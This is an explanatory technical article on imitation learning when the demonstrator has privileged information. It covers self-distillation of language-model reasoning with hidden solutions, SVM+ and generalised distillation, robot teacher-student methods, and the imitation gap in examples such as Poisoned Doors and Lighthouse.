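# Imitating demonstrators who already knew the answer

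## Demonstrators who know more than their students

In imitation learning, an AI system called the student learns a task by copying examples from a demonstrator, which can be a person, a program or another model. The demonstrator often has information that the student will lack once deployed, such as a map of the building or the answer to the problem. Researchers call this privileged information, and the student must act as the demonstrator did without it.

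For example, a writer might write up the solution to a math contest problem with the answer key open. The key shows that a certain substitution works, so the writer begins with it and leaves out the ideas that most people would have tried first. A developer then trains a language model to produce the same write-up from the question alone.

Mendes, Park and Ritter (2026), in *Making Expert Reasoning Learnable with Self-Distillation*, did this with a model as the writer. They took 903 problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for high-school students, and kept the 417 that a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, failed to solve in 32 attempts each. They gave a copy of the same model each problem with human solutions, and told it to reason "as if you are solving it for the first time" and never to cite the solutions. During training, the student's prompt contained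 the problem but no solution. Text written this way can jump to a known result without deriving it, so they added a penalty to discourage the student from copying such jumps.

The central question about this kind of training is whether the student learns to search or only learns to write as if it had searched. Searching means trying an approach, dropping it when it fails and checking the result. These two outcomes are hard to tell apart on problems close to the training data, where the right first move is already familiar.

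### How a model learns from examples

A policy is a rule that assigns a probability to every available action in each situation. A robot's policy at a junction might be to turn left with probability 0.7 and right with probability 0.3. For a language model, the situation is the text so far, and the action is the next token (a word or a piece of one). Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues (2018), in *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning*, divide the field into two branches. Behaviour cloning fits a policy directly to recorded pairs of situation and action. Inverse reinforcement learning infers the goal behind the demonstrations and then looks for a policy that serves it. ALVINN, a Carnegie Mellon project from 1988, was an early success of behaviour cloning. Its small neural network learned to steer a vehicle from images and drove it across North America.

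Next-token training is behaviour cloning applied to text. At each position the model gives a probability to every token that could follow, and training reduces the loss

L = −Σ log p(yₜ₊₁ | y₁, …, yₜ),

where yₜ is the token at position t. If the model gave the actual next token a probability of 1/4, that position adds log₂ 4 = 2 bits to the loss. Only the words on the page enter the formula. A solution that took a week of failed attempts and one copied from a key give exactly the same loss if the wording is the same.

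Many current models write a step-by-step reasoning trace before the answer. *Schoenfeld's Anatomy of Mathematical Reasoning by Language Models* (2025) compares these traces with the output of models not trained to write them. The ordinary models spend most of their text carrying out steps one after another, whereas the reasoning models go back and forth between exploring, monitoring and verifying. In correct solutions, exploring more often led to monitoring or a fresh analysis, while in incorrect ones the model tended to press on or stop early.

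Off-policy training uses text that someone else wrote. Its weakness is that the student learns to continue good beginnings, while its own beginnings contain mistakes that the demonstrations never covered. On-policy training uses the student's own attempts. In reinforcement learning from checkable answers, for example, the student writes several attempts at a problem, a program compares each final answer with the correct one, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. If two of eight attempts succeed, the average reward is 0.25, so each success is 0.75 above the average and each failure is 0.25 below it. If all eight fail, every reward equals the average and the student learns nothing from the problem.

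Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distilled Reasoner*, combine on-policy training with privileged information in a method they call on-policy self-distillation. One copy of the model, the teacher, sees the solution and scores the student's attempts token by token. In their example, the problem is to find the derivative of 3x² + 2x − 5 at x = 2. The teacher's prompt includes the working and the answer, 14, while the student's prompt contains only the problem.

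Some quantities from information theory help to measure how far a demonstrator's choices depend on what it knows:

- Entropy is the uncertainty in a choice, H(p) = −Σ p log₂ p. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has 0.47 bits.
- KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler) measures how far one probability distribution lies from another, D(p‖q) = Σ p log₂(p/q). With the nine-in-ten coin as p and the fair coin as q it is 0.53 bits. With the coins swapped it is 0.74 bits, so the order matters.
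- Mutual information is the amount by which learning one thing reduces the uncertainty about another. If a demonstrator always calls out the face of a hidden fair coin, the call and the coin share 1 bit. If the demonstrator ignores the coin, they share 0.

*Self-Distilled RLVR* (Yang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) uses mutual information to express how much a teacher's next token depends on a solution the student cannot see.

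### What the demonstrator may know

In robotics and simulated navigation, the extra knowledge is often a map or better senses. Designers frequently use a shortest-path program as the demonstrator. Weihs, Jain and colleagues (2020) point out in *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination* that such a program reads the environment's full graph of connections, while the student has only a partial view. Osa and colleagues describe a person who walks around an obstacle that the robot cannot sense. The robot learns the detour and repeats it where there is no obstacle. This kind of knowledge already exists when the student acts, and the student can sometimes recover part of it by looking around.

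The final answer to a problem is hindsight information, meaning privileged information that exists only after somebody has solved the problem. A full worked solution is also hindsight information, and it reveals the method as well as the result. In *One Symptom, Three Levers*, a review of on-policy self-distillation, Robert and Qader (2026) list weaker aids that developers can show a teacher instead, including a plan without the values, a rubric of what a good answer contains, and feedback on errors. They rank the bare final answer as the riskiest thing to show, because the student has no way to reconstruct it, but they say the evidence only partly supports this ranking.

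One form of hindsight is knowing the later outcome of an action, such as the error message that appears only after a program runs. *PAST* (2026) gives a small worked example of a teacher with this advantage. The student writes a string of binary digits by flipping a fair coin for each, and a checker accepts the string only if all the digits are the same. With ten digits, the student succeeds once in 512 attempts on average. The teacher sees the last digit of the student's finished attempt and outputs that digit at every position, so it always succeeds. Its choice at each step shares one full bit of information with a digit the student has not yet written. Without that digit, the teacher's advice is indistinguishable from a fair coin flip. This is already the student's policy, so training changes nothing.

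Demonstrators also bring tools and experience that never enter the record. A writer may have run some code before writing, or may remember a fact. The Alignment Forum post *behavior cloning is miscalibrated* gives the example of a person with plenty of common sense, who asks few clarifying questions. A student with less common sense copies the low rate of questions, guesses what it doesn't know, and then acts as confidently as the person did. The post extends the point to skill. If there is a small penalty for using a calculator, someone quick at mental arithmetic rarely uses one, and a student that is worse at arithmetic will also learn to avoid it, even though both have the same facts in front of them. The writer had this knowledge or skill all along, so the advantage doesn't come from hindsight. It is probably the hardest kind of advantage to remove from a data set, because nobody keeps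 a list of what a writer knew, and the post warns that when developers forget to supply something, the student gives no signal that anything is missing.

### Why developers train on such data

Decades of contest problems are online with solutions. Zhao and colleagues were motivated partly by the fact that reasoning data sets already contain reference solutions, which ordinary distillation from a larger model doesn't use. But new expert solutions to very hard problems could cost more than $1,000 each, according to Mendes and colleagues, which is a reason to get as much training as possible out of every existing solution.

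Few records show how people actually search for solutions. Xiang, Snell and colleagues (2025), in *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs*, observe that textbooks print advanced proofs without the thinking that led to them. Their example is the "windmill" problem from the 2011 International Mathematical Olympiad. Given a finite set of points, no three on a line, a line rotates about one point until it meets another, which becomes the new pivot, and so on forever. Contestants had to show that some starting choice makes every point serve as the pivot infinitely often. The proof takes a few sentences. It starts with a line that splits the points into two roughly equal halves, and the line keeps that split as it turns. Every other point also has a halving line through it, and when the rotating line becomes parallel to that line, the two must coincide.

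Xiang and colleagues report that only a handful of the more than 600 contestants solved the problem. Most tried standard tools such as the convex hull, the outline formed by the outermost points, without success. Those who succeeded experimented with drawings and small cases. The published proof omits both the failed attempts and the experiments. Its first step is the halving line, whose purpose becomes clear only in the last step, so a person has to find the whole proof before starting to write it. A model trained on the proof learns the halving line as the natural first step. Xiang and colleagues add that the solution is widely available online, with little or no discussion of why the convex hull fails.

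Human solutions also leave out routine steps that a reader can fill in. Mendes and colleagues argue that a model needs those steps, and report that training directly on expert solutions makes reasoning models much worse. So they had a model rewrite the solutions before training, which made them about four times as long on average. In some fields there is no written reasoning to expand. *LeAct* (2026) describes "silent" experts, such as a poker program, that produce good actions but no explanation. In that case, the student writes the missing reasoning itself, and the expert's actions are used to filter it.

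Developers have a further reason to give demonstrators the solution when problems are very hard. If a model fails every attempt at a problem, reinforcement learning has nothing to reward, and the 417 contest problems were close to that condition by design. *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning* (2026) tests whether access to the solution helps a 1.7-billion-parameter model continue from the student's own failed partial attempts. A copy with the reference solution in its prompt went on to a correct answer in 77% of cases, against 37% for the student alone. With an unrelated solution in the prompt, the figure was 32%, so the gain comes from the solution's content and not from a longer prompt.

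Self-distillation also needs no larger model as teacher. In the original method, the teacher starts out as the same network as the student, so its only initial advantage is the extra text in its prompt. The method generates far less text than reinforcement learning. Robert and Qader report that it used one attempt of at most 1,024 tokens per problem, while the reinforcement learning it competed with used eight attempts of up to 16,000. The saving in computation is smaller than the difference in tokens, because a self-distillation training step took nearly twice as long in a comparison they cite (20.6 seconds against 11.2). They count more than two hundred works on the approach by August 2026.

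## Extra information as an aid to learning

Privileged information can also help a student without changing what it has to copy. *A new learning paradigm* (Vapnik and Vashist, 2009) proposed this for classification, the task of sorting examples into categories. Human teachers add explanations, comments and comparisons to their examples, but a standard learning program gets only the examples and their correct labels. The paper called the extra material "privileged" information, which Vapnik had earlier called "hidden information". Robert and Qader trace on-policy self-distillation back to this theory.

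Ordinary classification starts from pairs (x, y), where x describes an example and y is its label. Learning using privileged information starts from triples (x, x*, y). The extra description x* exists only for the training examples, and the finished rule has to predict y from x alone. Vapnik and Izmailov (2015), in *Learning Using Privileged Information*, give three cases:

- A hospital wants to predict the outcome of an operation from facts known beforehand. Its records of past patients also describe complications during surgery and symptoms in the weeks after it.
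- A laboratory wants to recognise cancer in biopsy images, and a pathologist has written a report on each training image.
- A trader wants to predict whether a currency will rise, and the historical data include the prices that came later.

The surgical records and later prices are hindsight information, but the pathologist's report is not, because it describes the same image in more useful terms.

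### How SVM+ uses the extra description

SVM+ extends the support vector machine (SVM), a standard method for separating two classes, y = +1 and y = −1. An SVM gives each example a score, f(x) = w·x + b, and predicts the class from the sign of the score. Training looks for the smallest weights w that still put every example on the correct side with a score of at least 1. Real data rarely allow this, so the method grants each example an allowance ξᵢ ≥ 0, known as its slack, and minimises

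w·w + C Σ ξᵢ, subject to yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b) ≥ 1 − ξᵢ.

The constant C determines how heavily slack is penalized. A positive example with a score of 2 needs no slack, one with a score of 0.4 needs 0.6, and one on the wrong side with a score of −0.5 needs 1.5. Slack therefore measures how hard an example is for the rule to classify.

With N weights and n examples, an SVM has to estimate N + n quantities, because each example has its own slack variable. Vapnik and Izmailov suspect that this is why noisy problems need so much data. They imagine an oracle that supplies the slacks of the best possible rule. The learner then only has to estimate the N weights, and the bound on its excess error (how much worse it does than the best rule) shrinks in proportion to 1/n instead of 1/√n. They estimate that 320 examples with the oracle could give the same accuracy as 100,000 without it.

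No real teacher knows the slacks, but a teacher can describe the examples, and SVM+ estimates the slacks from the descriptions:

1. The teacher supplies a description xᵢ* of each training example.
2. SVM+ replaces the n separate slacks with one correcting function, ξᵢ = w*·xᵢ* + b*, which may not be negative on any training example.
3. It fits the rule and the correcting function together, minimising w·w + γ w*·w* + C Σ (w*·xᵢ* + b*) subject to yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b) ≥ 1 − (w*·xᵢ* + b*). The constant γ limits how complex the correcting function can become.
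4. It discards w* and b* and keeps f(x) = w·x + b.

Suppose a pathologist writes that a biopsy shows abnormal cells of unclear origin. The note suggests that the image is hard to classify, so the correcting function can give it a large slack, and the rule no longer has to fit it closely. This changes the example's influence but not its label. Sharoni and Sabato (2023), in *On the Capacity Limits of Privileged ERM*, cite a proof that an ordinary SVM can reproduce any SVM+ solution if each example has a suitable weight. Sharmanska, Quadrianto and Lampert (2014), in *Learning to Transfer Privileged Information*, similarly interpret the method as learning which examples are easy and which are hard. They used image tags, object attributes and bounding boxes as x*, and found that these could improve image classification.

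### What the faster rate requires

Learning from a real teacher matches the oracle's 1/n rate only if the correcting function can be learned quickly. One part of the error bound for SVM+ shrinks like 1/n, but another depends on how fast the estimated correcting function approaches the best one. In standard situations it does so at a rate of 1/√n, which cancels the gain. Vapnik and Izmailov expect a skilled teacher to choose descriptions that avoid this slower rate.

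In *On the Theory of Learning with Privileged Information* (2010), Pechyony and Vapnik set out conditions under which a more general method learns fast. Their analysis uses the VC dimension, which measures how flexible a class of rules is by the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. They claimed that the VC dimension of the combined problem is the sum of the VC dimensions of the rules on x and the correcting functions on x*.

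Sharoni and Sabato refute this with three training points. In their version, the correcting function marks examples to ignore, and an example has a loss of 1 if the rule gets it wrong or the function ignores it. Suppose the available rules produce the loss patterns 000, 001, 100 and 110, and the correcting functions produce 000, 001, 010 and 101. Each set can produce every combination of 0s and 1s on at most one point, so the sum is 2. But combining a pattern from each set gives all eight patterns on the three points (011, for example, comes from 001 and 010), so the true value is 3. After correcting the analysis, they conclude that no worst-case guarantee can beat ordinary learning unless the correcting functions are about as simple as the rules on x, or simpler. One natural use, where x* is a detailed scan and x is a cheap, blurry one, is therefore left without a guarantee.

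### Generalised distillation

Lopez-Paz, Bottou and colleagues (2015), in *Unifying Distillation and Privileged Information*, adapted the idea to any kind of learner. In ordinary distillation, a small model learns to reproduce the probabilities that a large model assigns to each class. Generalised distillation gives the two models different inputs:

1. Train a teacher fₜ to predict y from x*.
2. Compute a soft label for each example, sᵢ = σ(fₜ(xᵢ*)/T). Here σ is the softmax function, which turns scores into probabilities, and T is a temperature that evens them out. Scores of 2 and 0 become probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12 at T = 1, and 0.73 and 0.27 at T = 2.
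3. Train a student fₛ that sees only x, by minimising

(1/n) Σ [(1 − λ) ℓ(yᵢ, σ(fₛ(xᵢ))) + λ ℓ(sᵢ, σ(fₛ(xᵢ)))].

The loss ℓ is the cross-entropy, which is low when the student gives high probability to the right classes. The student learns only from the true labels when λ = 0 and only from the teacher when λ = 1. The procedure reduces to ordinary distillation when x* = x and the student is a much simpler model than the teacher. In Vapnik's setting the teacher is the simpler model, which is enough because a good description makes the problem easy.

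Lopez-Paz and colleagues tried four artificial problems with 50 features, 200 training examples and 10,000 test examples. The first column of numbers gives the accuracy of a model that has x* both in training and at test time.

| Privileged information x* | With x* in use | Student without a teacher | Distilled student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact distance from the true boundary (the labels are noisy) | 96% | 88% | 95% |
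| The features without their noise | 90% | 68% | 70% |
| The three features that matter, the same for every example | 98% | 89% | 97% |
| The three features that matter, different for every example | 96% | 55% | 56% |

Distillation worked in the first and third problems, where x* reveals something about the rule that holds for all examples. Once the student knows which three features matter, it can read them off any new x. In the second problem, the noise is unrelated to anything the teacher knows, so the student cannot learn to remove it, and the gain of two points is not statistically significant. In the fourth, the teacher knows where to look in each example, but the student cannot learn from this where to look in the next one. The teacher can solve the problem with a linear rule, while the student would need a more complicated rule than its model can express.

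A student can also learn to estimate x*. Ding and Akoglu (2026), in *Toward Privileged Foundation Models*, do this for models that make predictions from tables of data. Developers train such models on artificial tables, so they know the exact program that generated each one, but they normally discard that knowledge. Ding and Akoglu supply it during training and gradually replace it with the model's own estimate from the visible rows. In a test on detecting outliers, the model using its own estimates did about as well as one that still received the true parameters after training. Both learned faster than a model trained without the extra information.

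### Whether the extra information causes the gain

A student trained with a teacher often differs from an ordinary student in more than its access to x*. For example, it may have a different architecture or have used more total computation. In *Rethinking Knowledge Transfer in Learning Using Privileged Information*, Provodin, Katsimerou and colleagues (2024) re-ran several published experiments with controls for such differences.

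They first added data. In the problem with noisy labels, the distilled student scored 95% and the ordinary one 87% with 200 examples. With 1,000 examples the scores were 95% and 94%, and with 2,000 the distilled student had no advantage. They also trained for longer. In an experiment on handwritten digits, the teacher had seen 28-by-28-pixel images and the student 7-by-7 versions. The distilled student was ahead after 50 passes through the data, where the original experiment had stopped, but its lead vanished with more training. The original comparison also hadn't counted the 50 passes used to train the teacher.

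Provodin and colleagues ran two more controls that removed the privileged information altogether. The first used a task of predicting the forces in a robot arm's joints, where the original code divided the teacher's outputs by the temperature, which pushed them towards zero. Replacing the outputs with zeros matched the best result, so the teacher's knowledge had contributed nothing. The second tested TRAM, a method that trains a network with two output branches, only one of which sees x*, and then uses the other branch to make predictions. Feeding in zeros instead of x* gave the same performance on an artificial problem, which suggests that the benefit came from the network's design.

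They then tested both methods on four real data sets, covering online shopping, heart disease, asteroids and health records. Neither method beat an ordinary model on any of them. In the shopping data, the task was to predict purchases, and x* recorded clicks and items added to the cart. A model that could still use x* when making predictions scored 73.2 on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect. The ordinary model scored 63.1, and both methods' students scored 62.9.

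These results are strong evidence against crediting every reported gain to privileged information, but weaker evidence against the original theory. A faster learning rate helps mainly with small samples, so it would produce a lead that fades as data accumulate. Provodin and colleagues accept that extra information helps with little data in artificial problems, but say that nobody has yet shown this in realistic ones. For self-distillation in language models, Robert and Qader call for comparable controls with empty or random privileged information.

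The shopping data also show that very informative extra features can be useless to the student. *PG-SFT* (2026), a paper on training AI agents, cites earlier findings that stronger privileged features do not necessarily produce better students. *Quantifying the Value of Privileged Information Using a PAC-Bayesian Approach* (Bokov, Schmitt and colleagues, 2026) defines the potential of x* as the error of a model that never sees it minus the error of a model that sees it in both training and use. How much of this potential a student realises depends on how its designers turn the second model into a rule that uses only x, for example by averaging its predictions over the values of x* that are likely given x. In the shopping data, the potential was about ten points and the students realised none of it.

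### Robots that recover what the teacher saw

Robotics has some of the clearest successes, probably because a robot can often work out from its own sensors what the teacher was told. *Prompt-responsive Object Retrieval with Memory-augmented Student-Teacher Learning* (Mosbach and Behnke, 2025) describes two influential methods. One of them, "Learning by Cheating" (Chen et al., 2020), trains a driving agent. Learning to drive from camera images combines two hard problems, perceiving the road and controlling the car, and the method separates them. A teacher first learns to imitate an expert driver using the exact state of the surroundings. A student that sees only images then learns to imitate the teacher. Much of what the teacher receives directly, such as the positions of other cars, is visible in the images, so the student can learn to find it.

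The second method, Rapid Motor Adaptation (RMA), handles quantities that no single observation reveals. Developers often train robots in simulators that change physical settings, such as friction, from one run to the next. In RMA, the teacher receives these settings, and the student infers them from its recent observations. For instance, if a walking robot's foot has just slipped, that is evidence that the ground is slippery. Margolis and colleagues later used the same approach for agile movement over varied terrain. They gave the teacher the settings because a teacher without them would learn to move too cautiously.

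More recently, *Plan-Conditioned Imitation for Robust Object Retrieval under Self-Occlusion in Dense Clutter* (Boyalakuntla, Pawar and colleagues, 2026) trained a robot arm to push objects aside until its gripper could reach a target. The arm blocks the camera's view of some objects as it works. The teacher receives the position of every object at each step, while the student receives only the positions of visible objects. The student also has a memory of earlier observations and a plan that the teacher computed once, before the first push. In each test, objects were up to 15 millimetres in each direction from the positions assumed in the plan, so following the plan without adjustment was not enough.

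In 511 simulated scenes, the student succeeded 90.7% of the time and the teacher 96.7%. Replaying the plan without looking succeeded in 43.4% of scenes, and a student without memory in 85.8%. The choice of training situations made a larger difference than memory. The student succeeded 66.7% of the time when it learned only from situations the teacher had reached, and 87.8% when it learned from the same number of teacher labels on situations it had reached itself. On a real arm, the student succeeded in 90% of 40 trials and the teacher in 95%. The teacher needed a full view of the scene, so the arm had to withdraw about 17 times per trial. The teacher took 193 seconds on average and the student 67.

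### Helping a student learn and giving it something to copy

In SVM+, the extra description x* changes how much each example counts, but the student still learns to predict the same labels. A poor description can waste data or distort the rule, but the student never has to reproduce a judgement that depends on x*. In distillation and the robot systems, the target is a soft label or an action that depends partly on the teacher's privileged information, and training rewards the student for matching it.

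Copying the effects of a hidden quantity on the teacher's actions is harmless when the student can work out that quantity for itself. But Boyalakuntla and colleagues point out that two situations can look identical to the student and still call for different actions from the teacher. The student can then at best learn a mixture of the two actions.

The contest write-up's opening substitution, which was taken from the answer key, is also a target of this kind. If the question contains a reason to try it, the student can learn that reason. Otherwise, the student learns to open with substitutions it has no reason to expect will work.

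## What a student learns when it cannot see what the demonstrator sees

Suppose each contest problem of a certain type can be solved by only one of three substitutions, and the student cannot tell from the question which one. A writer with the answer key always opens with the right one. If each substitution is right equally often, a student trained on the write-ups learns to open with each a third of the time, in the writer's confident wording. Weihs and colleagues call the difference between the demonstrator's behaviour and the student's imitation the imitation gap. They proved that a student that imitates as well as possible follows the demonstrator's policy averaged over all the hidden information consistent with what the student sees.

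### Why the best imitation is an average

Let s be the full situation, including its hidden parts, and let o be the student's view of it. The demonstrator takes action a with probability π(a|s), and the student takes it with probability q(a|o). Training minimises the cross-entropy

L = −E[Σₐ π(a|s) log q(a|o)],

where E is the average over the situations that come up in training. The proof is short:

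1. Group together all the situations that give the student the same view o. The student has to use the same probabilities in all of them.
2. Within a group only the demonstrator's probabilities vary, so the group's loss is −Σₐ π̄(a|o) log q(a|o), where π̄(a|o) is the average of π(a|s) over the group.
3. This loss equals H(π̄) + D(π̄‖q). The student has no influence on the entropy H(π̄), and the KL divergence falls to zero only when q = π̄.

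The proof already assumes that the student's model can represent any policy based on o and that training finds the minimum, so a larger network or more demonstrations cannot close the gap.

The average depends on how often each hidden possibility occurs in training. If the first of the three substitutions were right 80% of the time and the other two 10% each, the student would open with the first 80% of the time. Its opening choice would then be right in 66% of cases, compared with 80% if it always chose the first. Imitation teaches the student to match the demonstrator's frequencies, even though another strategy can succeed more often given what the student sees.

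### Poisoned Doors

Weihs and colleagues use a game called Poisoned Doors to show how much harm this can do. In the version with four doors, door 1 always gives a reward of 1, but it opens only with a code that the player has to discover by trial and error. The code is the same in every episode. The other three doors open without a code. One gives a reward of 2 and the other two give −2, and the game randomly picks the good door in each episode.

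The expert knows which door is good, opens it at once and earns 2. A student that sees only four closed doors learns the expert's average behaviour, which is to open door 2, 3 or 4 with probability 1/3 each. Its expected reward is

(1/3)(2) + (2/3)(−2) = −2/3.

With N doors the formula is −2(N − 3)/(N − 1), which approaches −2 as the number of doors grows.

The best policy for a player without the expert's knowledge is to learn the code and always open door 1, the safe door, for a reward of 1. Lack of information therefore accounts for 1 of the 8/3 difference in reward between the expert and the student. The remaining 5/3 comes from imitation, because the expert never uses the safe door, so the student never learns to use it.

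In the experiments, the code had ten digits, each 0, 1 or 2, giving 59,049 possibilities. Students trained only by imitation scored −0.59 on average, close to the predicted −0.67. Students trained only by reinforcement learning scored 0, so they avoided the poisoned doors but did not find the code. Students trained with both scored −0.17. Weihs and colleagues argue that starting with imitation is worse here than not using it, because the student must first unlearn the habit of opening the other doors and then still find the code by chance. Their method, which relies on imitation only where the student can reproduce the teacher's choice, scored 1.

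### Lighthouse and the missing search

In Poisoned Doors, the student could not find out which door was good before opening one. Lighthouse, a second example from Weihs and colleagues, lets the student find the goal by exploring. The student starts in the middle of a corridor, and the goal is at the left or right end with equal probability. The student can see only a short distance, but it remembers where it has been. The teacher knows where the goal is and walks straight to it.

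A sensible player without this knowledge would pick a direction and keep going until the end of the corridor came into view. If the goal wasn't there, the player would turn round and walk to the other end. The teacher's instructions don't include this plan. Until the student sees an end, the teacher says "left" in half of the situations that look the same to the student and "right" in the other half. The best imitator therefore moves left or right at random at every step. Once it can see one end, it knows where the goal is and walks straight there.

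The number of extra steps the imitator takes grows quickly with the length of the corridor. Suppose there are ten cells on each side of the start and the agent sees one cell ahead. The teacher needs 10 steps. The sensible player needs 19 on average, 9 to see an end and then 10 to reach the goal. The imitator also needs 10 steps on average after it sees an end, but its random walk takes an average of 81 steps to get that far, for a total of 91. The imitator could find all the information it lacks in the corridor, but it doesn't learn to search because the teacher never had to search and so never included searching in its instructions.

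This result holds when the training situations come from random wandering and the teacher supplies the right move at each point. In recordings of the teacher's own walks, a first step to the right always means that the goal is on the right. A student with memory can then make a different mistake, which is to treat its own first step as evidence of where the goal is.

Weihs and colleagues also trained students on a two-dimensional version, with 25 training runs for each combination of the student's and teacher's range of vision. Students came close to the best possible result when the teacher could see exactly as far as they could. They did much worse when the teacher could see even slightly farther. But the widest differences in range did not always produce the worst students, so the size of the teacher's advantage only roughly predicts how badly the student does.

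Their tests in realistic simulated homes fit the same pattern. In one task, the student was given the coordinates of its destination, and imitation alone succeeded in 76.7% of cases, against 79.0% for reinforcement learning. In another, the student had to find a given kind of object, such as a type of furniture, without being told where it was. Imitation succeeded in 13.6% of cases and reinforcement learning in 31.6%. Imitation fell much further behind in the task that required a search, though the two tasks used different simulators, so the comparison isn't controlled.

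### The part of the loss that no student can remove

Yang and colleagues derive a related result for language models. Let X be the question together with the text so far, R the solution that only the teacher sees, and Y the next token. The teacher's probabilities P_T(y|r) depend on the solution, and P̄_T(y) is their average over all the solutions that could go with X. The student's probabilities are P_S(y). Then

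average of D(P_T(·|r) ‖ P_S) over r = D(P̄_T ‖ P_S) + I(Y; R | X).

To prove this, we split log(P_T/P_S) inside the KL divergence into log(P_T/P̄_T) + log(P̄_T/P_S). The first term averages to the mutual information between the teacher's token and the solution, by definition. The second term depends on r only through the weight P_T(y|r), which averages over r to P̄_T(y).

The student appears only in D(P̄_T ‖ P_S), which is zero when the student matches the averaged teacher. Weihs and colleagues arrive at the same policy, and the decomposition also shows how much loss remains there, which is the mutual information between R and Y. In Poisoned Doors, R is the good door and Y is the door the expert opens. The expert's choice reveals the good door completely, so the mutual information is log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. A student that opens the three doors with probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4 has an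 average loss of 1.67 bits, of which training can remove only 0.08.

The loss is also a poor guide to reward, as a comparison of three policies for the four doors shows:

| Policy | Average reward | Loss against the expert |
|---|---|---|
| Open the good door (requires the hidden knowledge) | 2 | 0 bits |
| Open door 2, 3 or 4 at random | −0.67 | 1.58 bits |
| Open the safe door 99% of the time, otherwise door 2, 3 or 4 at random | 0.98 | 8.23 bits |

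Imitation training would move a student from the third policy to the second. This would lower the training loss by more than six bits, but it would also turn an expected gain of money into an expected loss.

*Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning* also proves that the best imitator is on average at least as uncertain as its teacher. In the doors example, the expert's choice has an entropy of 0 bits and the student's has 1.58. A language model that copies a well-informed teacher should therefore spread its probability over more possible next tokens wherever the solution determines what comes next.

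A large leftover is not always harmful. If a teacher's solution uses one of two equally good words and the teacher repeats that word, the leftover is one bit, but the student loses nothing by choosing either word. In the coin-flipping example from *PAST*, the leftover is also one bit, and training changes nothing.

### How much of the measured difference comes from the solution

In experiments by Yang and colleagues, when the teacher was the same model with a solution in its prompt, the divergence between student and teacher fell briefly, then levelled off near its starting value. The divergence fell steadily when the teacher was a separate model that saw only what the student saw. They take the levelling off as a sign that the student had reached the leftover term.

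But a measured divergence can include much besides the content of the solution. *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning* found that, in a model with 1.7 billion parameters, 55% of the divergence came from a formatting template that puts the teacher into its step-by-step reasoning mode, 15% from the instructions and layout around the solution, and 30% from the solution's content. In a model with 4 billion parameters, the content's share was 17%. A student can learn to imitate the effects of a fixed template because they don't depend on anything hidden. These figures come from different models than the ones Yang and colleagues used, so they don't refute the explanation, but they show that the starting divergence alone isn't enough to determine how high the floor is.

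The gains from training also seem to come largely from what the teacher can do without seeing the solution. In *What Does Privileged Information Add to On-Policy Self-Distillation?*, Zhang, Chow and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model with several kinds of teacher. Each teacher had reasoning mode on and scored short answers that the student had written with reasoning mode off. The student's accuracy rose by 1.8 percentage points when the teacher's prompt contained no solution, by 1.7 points when it contained the answer to a different problem, and by 3.1 points when it contained a polished solution to the right problem. The right solution's 1.3-point advantage over no solution did not remain statistically significant after correcting for tests of six kinds of reference. In a second model family, giving the teacher a full reasoning trace added a clearer 2 points halfway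 through training, but all the students had fallen below their starting accuracy by the end.

### Whether noisy updates turn into memorised solutions

The leftover term doesn't depend on the student's parameters, so it contributes nothing to the average gradient (the direction in which training changes the parameters). Yang and colleagues point out that this isn't true of the gradient from a single training example. If the student already opens doors 2, 3 and 4 with probability 1/3 each, and the good door in the next example is door 2, the update raises the score of door 2 in proportion to 2/3 and lowers the scores of doors 3 and 4 in proportion to 1/3 each. When the good door is 3 or 4, the update raises that door's score and lowers the other two in the same way. The three updates add up to zero, but the individual updates don't shrink, even though the student has nothing left to learn.

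Yang and colleagues give a formula for the size of these deviations that, as their appendix notes, leaves out cross terms between different tokens. They call the result a lower bound, which is too strong because the cross terms can be negative. The main point doesn't depend on the formula, since the deviations vanish only when the teacher ignores the solution.

From this they divide training into two phases. At first the student is far from the averaged teacher, the useful part of each update outweighs the deviations, and accuracy rises. Later the useful part shrinks while the deviations stay the same size. According to Yang and colleagues, the deviations then accumulate and drive the model to store links between questions and their solutions, and accuracy falls. In their experiments, accuracy peaked within the first 10 to 20 steps and then declined, while the model referred more and more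 often to a solution it did not have. *DemoPSD* (2026), a later paper on self-distillation, repeats the account as an established explanation. But Yang and colleagues argue only in words that noisy updates lead to memorising, and their argument has some weak points.

Any model trained on small batches of examples receives updates that cancel on average. These updates usually make the parameters jitter around a solution, and smaller steps reduce the jitter. They can push the model steadily towards memorising only if it keeps some of them and undoes others. Yang and colleagues suggest that it keeps the ones that encode links between questions and solutions, because these lower the loss later in training.

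Whether memorising solutions lowers the loss depends on the data. If a question can come with several solutions, memorising one of them doesn't help, and no setting of the parameters brings the loss below the leftover term. If each question always comes with the same solution, a model that recognises the question can recall the solution. The loss can then fall to zero, so the leftover term is no longer a floor on the training data. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that each of their training questions has one solution, but they treat it as random because the student cannot see it. Their proof of the floor therefore assumes that a question's solution can vary, while their account of memorising needs it to be fixed.

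An example of the second case is a set of 1,000 training rooms, each with four doors, a number on the wall, and a good door that never changes. A student with enough capacity can memorize the good door for each room number and imitate the expert perfectly. In a new room, it has no memorized answer. It may still open a door with complete confidence, but it will be right one time in three.

The timing also makes it doubtful that stored pairs caused the decline here. The main experiments used batches of 256 questions from a data set of about 123,000. If the diagnostic runs used the same settings, 100 steps covered about 25,600 questions, few of them repeated. A stored solution lowers the loss only when its question comes up again. Memorising is more plausible when training repeats a few hundred contest problems many times.

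Policy averaging offers a simpler explanation for some of the same behaviour. If a teacher tends to mention "the reference solution" whatever that solution contains, the averaged teacher mentions it too. A student can learn this habit from the useful part of the updates without linking any question to its solution. Yang and colleagues' decomposition therefore shows that a floor exists but not why accuracy fell.

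### When hidden information does no harm

Some demonstrators use information that the student never needs. *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim, 2020) gives an exact criterion for when this is the case. In its example, a car learns from drone recordings of motorway traffic. The drone records the positions and speeds of the cars, but the human driver also watches the tail light of the car in front, which the drone cannot see.

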